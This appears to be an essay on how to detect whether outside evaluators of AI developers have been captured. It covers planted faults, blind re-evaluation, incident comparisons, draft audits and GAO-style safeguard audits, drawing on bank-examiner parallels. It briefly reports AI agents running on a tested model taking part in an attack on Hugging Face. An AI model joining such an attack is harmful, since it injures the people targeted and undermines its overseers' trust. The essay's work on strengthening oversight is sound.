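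Someone other than the developer should choose which faults to plant. A developer benefits when the public trusts its evaluator, so it might secretly tip her off to make her look competent. The planted faults also have to stay out of live systems, and the evaluator should learn about them before she publishes.

### Asking a second team

In a blind re-evaluation, a second team judges a sample of the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. The back-checks in Gujarat worked this way. The bank examiners' rotation was a looser version, since the state and federal teams knew each other's ratings.

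Honest teams will often disagree about AI models, so the direction of their disagreements is more informative than the number. Suppose two teams assess 40 pieces of evidence and disagree on 12. If they were equally strict, each would be harsher about half the time, and the chance that the second team would be harsher in at least 11 of the 12 would be about three in a thousand. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar check on the banks. After accounting for how much the examiners disagreed in either direction, they still found that banks were more likely to get into trouble when the federal rating had been the harsher one.

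A lopsided result shows that the teams apply different standards, but the second team may be wrong. It might be too harsh, or work for an evaluator that a rival company favours. A third team could judge the disputed items, ideally without knowing which company they came from, though there are so few developers that its members could often guess.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

Incidents provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If an overseer rated a company's monitoring as good and the monitoring then failed, somebody should ask what she saw and when.

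The comparison is fair only for matters the overseer had a chance to judge. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the month before agents running on that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can infer very little about METR's independence from this, because its remote test did not cover how OpenAI isolated its agents.

Serious incidents are also rare, so it could take years to judge one evaluator this way. A good overseer may prevent the incidents she warned about, which makes her warnings look exaggerated. Near misses, such as cases where a monitor failed but no harm followed, would give more data. But companies hold most of those records, and one that had captured its overseer would have little reason to volunteer them.

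### Comparing drafts

An auditor could also compare the draft report that an evaluator sends to the company with the published version, and sort the changes into corrections that the company supported with evidence, removals of confidential material, and changes of emphasis or tone. Companies rarely object to findings that are too positive, so most changes will benefit them even when the evaluator is independent. A conclusion that was softened without a recorded reason is better evidence of capture.

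Comparing drafts with the published report is the best test for the kind of pressure that METR's investigators admitted to after the Hugging Face attack. Their drafts might show whether the pressure changed a few adjectives or something readers needed to know. But drafts don't show what an evaluator decided not to write down, and evaluators who expect an audit may soften more of their findings before the first draft. Planting faults to see whether evaluators report them is a better way to detect that.

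### Auditing the safeguards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tried a less direct approach. In reports on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks in 2017 and on supervision by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2019, it treated capture as a risk that agencies should manage, much as they would fraud. The auditors examined whether the agencies had policies to protect examiners' independence and how well they carried them out, rather than trying to identify captured examiners.

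The GAO found that the Federal Reserve had such policies but needed to implement them better. It concluded that the Comptroller's office could do more about the risk of capture, including keeping better records of how examiners reached their decisions. Without those records, nobody can later tell whether an examiner dropped a finding because the bank disproved it or to avoid an argument.

An audit like this is cheap, doesn't require accusing anyone, and can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. But an agency with excellent paperwork could pass even if its staff were thoroughly captured. The GAO's approach works best for ensuring that evidence exists for the other tests.

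Someone also has to run those tests. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wants inspectors general to look for capture, but Carpenter worries that they are already too busy. He is also wary of universities, since many depend on money from companies and government. AI, too, has a shortage of qualified people with no ties to the companies.

### What today's arrangements would allow

None of the published terms at Anthropic or OpenAI provides for planted faults, but this would be the easiest test to add. Evaluators already read transcripts and query copies of models, so a third party could insert the faults with the developer's help, and nobody would need new access. METR would be a good evaluator to test first because its reputation could survive a few misses.

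Blind re-evaluation is harder because METR is the only outside organisation with deep access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's four assessors answer different questions. The developers would have to let in a second team, or let the first share its evidence. The European Commission could do more without their consent, because the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Those experts could repeat some of the tests a private evaluator had already run.

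The British and American testing institutes are the closest parallel to the two bank examiners, because they have sometimes tested the same models. In their safety documents, developers credit the British institute with more discoveries, but it also has a much larger staff. Differences in resources explained part of the gap between the bank examiners too. The American institute no longer publishes its results, so outsiders can't compare the two institutes' findings directly.

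Outsiders can only partly compare evaluators' reports with later incidents. Developers disclose some incidents and the European AI Office receives reports of others, but its commissioner says it lacks an overall picture. Evaluators could help by stating in each report which failures they would have expected to detect, so readers know which later incidents count against them.

Evaluators can keep their drafts, but their confidentiality agreements would probably stop an outside auditor from reading them. Developers could agree in the contract to let one named person, with no ties to either side, read the drafts and the company's comments a year later and publish a short opinion. That person would also need the log of access requests the company refused, since a draft may look mild only because the company never showed the evaluator the most serious problems.
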